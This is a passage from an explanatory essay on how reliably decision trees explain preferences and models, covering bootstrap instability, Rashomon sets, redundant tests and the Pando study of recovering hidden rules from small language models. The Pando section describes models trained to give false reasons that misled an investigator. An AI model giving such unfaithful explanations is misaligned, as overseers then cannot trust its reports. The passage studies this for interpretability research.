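That reconstruction is plausible, but the bias in the recordings can't be the whole cause. When the formula chose between the same recordings, the resulting car drove as well as the first agent, so something about the people's choices must also have contributed. Touching an obstacle would have been the right thing to penalise, and the program had a feature for it, but Bewley and Lecue suggest that people may not have penalised collisions consistently enough for the tree to use it. The survey also used a different procedure. With the formula, the program updated the tree every 60 choices and used it to pick the next pairs, but in the survey it had to choose all the pairs at random. Bewley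 and Lecue couldn't explain the odd split left out of the tree above, which tested whether the goal was more than about 39° to one side, and they attributed it to chance.

The direction the car faced had taken the place of collisions because the two were correlated in the data. Correlated features can replace each other in any tree, and chance may determine which one the program picks. Suppose a tenant has made 100 choices between flats, and larger flats tend to cost more. Splitting on rent predicts 80 of the choices correctly, and splitting on size predicts 78. Both are right on 74 choices, rent alone on 6, and size alone on 4. The program splits on rent because it predicts just two more choices correctly than size does.

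To see how fragile this is, the program can draw a bootstrap sample, which is 100 choices picked at random from the original 100 with repeats allowed, and grow the tree again. In about one sample in five, size would beat rent and the tree would start with a different question, although the tenant's tastes hadn't changed. The two would tie in another one in ten. With 1,000 choices in the same proportions, size would win only about 2% of the time.

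*SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) measures how well a single tree shows which features matter. For each dataset, the researchers drew 20 bootstrap samples and found the best tree of depth 4 and the 10,000 best trees. They ranked the features by how much worse the trees became without each one, then compared the single best tree's ranking with the ranking from all 10,000.

The two rankings put at least 85% of pairs of features in the same order on only five datasets. They agreed on about 86% of pairs for data about diabetes, but on only 51% for data about annealing steel, which is no better than shuffling the features. Some of this disagreement is harmless. Removing a feature that the best tree doesn't use can't make that tree worse, so a single tree can't rank the features it leaves out.

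The top of the ranking was steadier. On 19 datasets, the five most important features were mostly the same with one tree as with 10,000. Using the best 100 trees instead of one raised this to 26 datasets, and the full rankings then agreed well on 17. Readers can therefore trust the group of features a tree uses more than their order, and looking at 100 good trees is much better than looking at one.

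### How many trees fit equally well

A Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as accurate as the best one. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents TreeFARMS, the first program to list every tree in such a set for real datasets. It can do this because it skips large groups of trees that it proves are too inaccurate to belong.

Some of the trees in these lists express the same rule. Suppose a tenant accepts a flat only if it is both cheap and close to work. One tree tests the rent first and another tests the journey first, but they accept exactly the same flats. A reader may still take the first test for the more important one. McTavish, Boner and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees*, point out that a common measure of importance also depends on the order of the tests. It scores each feature by how much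 its splits reduce the mixture of answers. If half the flats are cheap and half are close, independently of each other, the feature tested second scores twice as high as the feature tested first.

McTavish and colleagues avoid this by translating each tree into the shortest set of conditions that lead to each answer, such as "accept if cheap and close". Trees that always give the same answers have the same translation. The researchers used these translations to count how many different rules TreeFARMS had found.

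| What the trees predict | Trees nearly as good as the best | Different rules among them |
|---|---|---|
| Whether someone is arrested again | 12,785 | 2,135 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 666 | 55 |
| Whether a wine is rated highly | 6,936 | 1,409 |
| Whether a breast tumour is malignant | 24,052 | 4,657 |

At least 79% of the trees in each set were duplicates, with the same rule drawn in a different way. This affects counts of how often a feature appears, because a rule that can be drawn in 50 ways counts 50 times as much as a rule that can be drawn in only one.

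Marques-Silva (2025), in *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees*, accepts that duplicates distort such counts but finds that the method takes exponential time on some trees. It can also misjudge whether two trees are equivalent unless it meets two conditions, one of which is hard to guarantee. The running time is unlikely to be a problem for trees small enough to read.

Removing the duplicates still leaves 2,135 rules that predict rearrest about equally well but disagree about some people. The exact number depends on how much worse than the best tree a tree can be and still be counted. A reader who sees only one of these rules can't conclude that predicting well requires that rule. The whole set supports firmer conclusions. If every good rule tests the number of past crimes, predicting well probably requires that feature. If some good rules leave out age, a developer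 who would rather not use age can choose one of those.

Developers who refit a tree regularly may also want to avoid getting a new set of questions each time. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) measures how different two trees are by finding the best match between their paths, then picks the most stable tree from a collection. A stable tree is convenient for readers but can still be wrong, since a bias throughout the data will produce the same fault every time.

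### Tests that make no difference

When a tree rejects a loan or sends a patient to a ward, the natural explanation is the path the case took. But some of the tests on that path may have had no effect on the outcome. Suppose a tenant accepts any flat that is cheap and close to work, and also any flat that has a garden and is on a quiet street:

- Is the flat cheap?
  - Yes: is it close to work?
    - Yes: accept
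    - No: does it have a garden?
      - Yes: is the street quiet?
        - Yes: accept
        - No: reject
      - No: reject
  - No: does it have a garden?
    - Yes: is the street quiet?
      - Yes: accept
      - No: reject
    - No: reject

The rule about gardens and quiet streets appears under both answers to the first question, so the tree accepts any flat with a garden on a quiet street, whatever its rent or distance from work. But if such a flat is cheap and far from work, it passes through four tests before the tree accepts it, and its path wrongly suggests that the low rent helped.

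This example is adapted from Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020). *On Explaining Decision Trees* shows that removing any of the tree's tests would change the answer for some flat, so the tree isn't badly built. The repetition is unavoidable because a tree has to start with one feature, and the rule can be satisfied in two separate ways. With more such pairs of features, the longest path includes every feature, even though two of them still settle the answer.

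A program can find the needless tests on a path by ignoring one test at a time and checking whether the outcome could change. In the example above, every "reject" leaf requires either no garden or a noisy street, so the flat couldn't reach one whatever its rent or journey, and the tests on those two features are each needless. Ignoring the garden would allow the flat to reach a "reject" leaf, so that test has to stay.

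Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, measured how common needless tests are in trees grown by two programs on 67 datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths contained at least one needless test with the first program, which they limited to depth 6, and 46.9% did with the second. Optimal trees were no better, with needless tests on 55% to 75% of paths in the examples taken from earlier papers. All 24 published example trees that they checked also contained needless tests, including the first tree pictured in the 1984 book that introduced CART.

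Izza and colleagues conclude that trees shouldn't count as interpretable, if that means giving short explanations. This is too harsh on trees that people read as a whole, since the tree still gives the right answer for every flat. But the criticism is fair when someone explains a single decision by reading out the path, which can include needless tests. Removing these tests is quick, taking an average of 0.06 seconds per tree with the first program and 0.29 seconds with the second.

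Preference trees need extra care because they usually end in scores or probabilities, which a test can affect even when it doesn't change the decision. One of the trees in the 2020 paper predicts whether someone will play tennis. It tests the humidity first, although an overcast sky is enough for it to predict "play" whatever the humidity. But the leaf for normal humidity has a confidence of only 83.3%, so the humidity can still matter to someone who wants to know how likely a game is. In a utility tree where every leaf has its own score, a test may change the margin between two flats without changing which one wins.

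### When a tree imitates another model

The trees discussed so far are themselves the learned models. A tree that imitates a neural network has the same limits, and it may also fail to describe the network.

A fidelity figure needs a baseline. If a network accepts 90% of flats, a single-leaf tree that accepts everything has 90% fidelity but explains none of the rejections. Fidelity also depends on which cases the developer tried. Suppose a network had learned the true CartPole rule, including the limit on the cart's position, and someone fitted a tree to its outputs on Kalra and Brown's recordings. The tree could agree with the network almost every time while testing only the pole's angle, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the network ignored the cart's position.

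Imitating a network has one advantage over learning from people, which is that a developer can run the network on as many invented cases as they like, including upright poles near the edge, whereas a person tires after a few hundred choices. More cases also make the tree's structure more consistent from one run to the next. *Approximation Trees* (2018) describes an experiment that imitated the same random forest 100 times. When the researchers generated all the cases at the start, almost every tree with six layers had a unique structure. A few structures accounted for many of the trees when the program instead kept generating cases at each split until one candidate split was clearly best.

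The first result is less serious than it sounds, because the researchers counted two trees as different if any feature or threshold differed. A tree with six levels of splits can have 63 splits in total. If each split independently came out the same 95% of the time, the whole tree would come out the same only 4% of the time. Many of the unique trees may have given nearly the same answers.

Measuring the stability of each split is more informative. *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-box Machine Learning Models* (2022) does this by estimating how likely the program is to choose each feature for a given split, then how much the threshold varies when it chooses that feature. A developer could use bootstrap samples to report the same two things for a preference tree. The tenant would learn much more from "Rent in 95% of samples, with a threshold between £1,150 and £1,250"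 than from "£1,200".

None of this shows that the network works like a tree. With enough cases, the program will settle on one tree even if the network is adding up hundreds of small influences. Similarly, the trees Li fitted to language models' judgements don't show that those models work like trees.

### Recovering a rule that is already known

Researchers usually can't check whether an explanation of a language model is right, because they don't know how the model actually makes its decisions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training 720 small language models to follow randomly generated decision trees. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about buying a car, choosing a film or breaking a safety policy, based on ten facts such as a car's colour or horsepower. The trees had depths of 1 to 4, and the researchers kept only models that followed their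 tree in more than 95% of cases.

Two language models then acted as an investigator. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's decisions, chosen at random, and wrote down the rule the model seemed to be following. GPT-4.1 applied that rule to 90 new cases. The table shows how often its answers matched the model's real decisions, for models that hadn't learned to explain themselves. The third column is a rough calculation that assumes every leaf is equally common.

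| Depth of hidden tree | Leaves | Leaves with no example, on average | Accuracy from examples alone | Accuracy with the best extra tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.0 | 94.4% | 96.6% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.2 | 83.9% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 8 | 2.1 | 64.5% | 70.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 8.4 | 57.2% | 60.8% |

At depth 4, the investigator did little better than guessing. Up to 60% of a model's answers could be the same, so always giving the more common answer might have done as well. This is because ten examples can't reach all 16 leaves, and on average they miss about half, as the third column shows. A better investigator wouldn't have helped much. The researchers wrote a program that knew the rule was a tree and took a vote among trees that fitted the ten examples. It averaged 77.1% across the four depths, against 75.0% for the language models.

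Some of the 720 models had learned to give reasons for their answers. One group gave true reasons, and another gave false ones that mentioned only facts the hidden tree never used. True reasons raised the investigator's average accuracy from 73.0% to 81.8%. False reasons lowered it from 75.0% to 73.1%, a drop that could be due to chance, but they misled the investigator about the rule. The investigator named facts from the false explanation in 21.8% of cases, compared with 15.2% expected by chance, and was worse at identifying the facts that mattered.

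The researchers then gave the investigator information from inside the models. Gradient methods, which calculate how strongly the answer responds to small changes in each fact, raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points when the reasons were false or absent. The best of these methods, relevance patching, is the extra tool in the table. Several other popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that some of these mostly detected which facts were in the question and revealed little about whether the model used them. An AI agent also tested 78 versions of the investigator over about 25 hours. The best version added several other changes to relevance patching, which made it only 1 or 2 points more accurate than the investigator with relevance patching alone.

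The gradient methods were better at finding the relevant facts than at recovering the rule. At depth 4, relevance patching raised the investigator's score for naming the right facts from 34.0 to 56.7 out of 100, but the investigator's predictions improved by less than 4 points. Someone who knows that a model uses rent, journey time, noise and gardens still needs the thresholds and exceptions to predict its answers.

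These models were small, and their rules used clearly labelled facts, so a large chatbot would probably be harder to investigate. Zhong and colleagues don't claim that the models store their rules as trees. An investigator could recover a hidden tree perfectly and predict nearly all of a model's decisions without knowing how the model computes them.

But the test was harder than a real investigation in one way, because the investigator couldn't choose its examples. Someone with access to a model can take one case and change one fact at a time. If the case has ten yes-or-no facts, they need only ten more questions to learn which facts can reverse the decision on their own. As a next step, Zhong and colleagues suggest letting investigators choose their questions, especially for deeper trees, where random examples often miss important branches.
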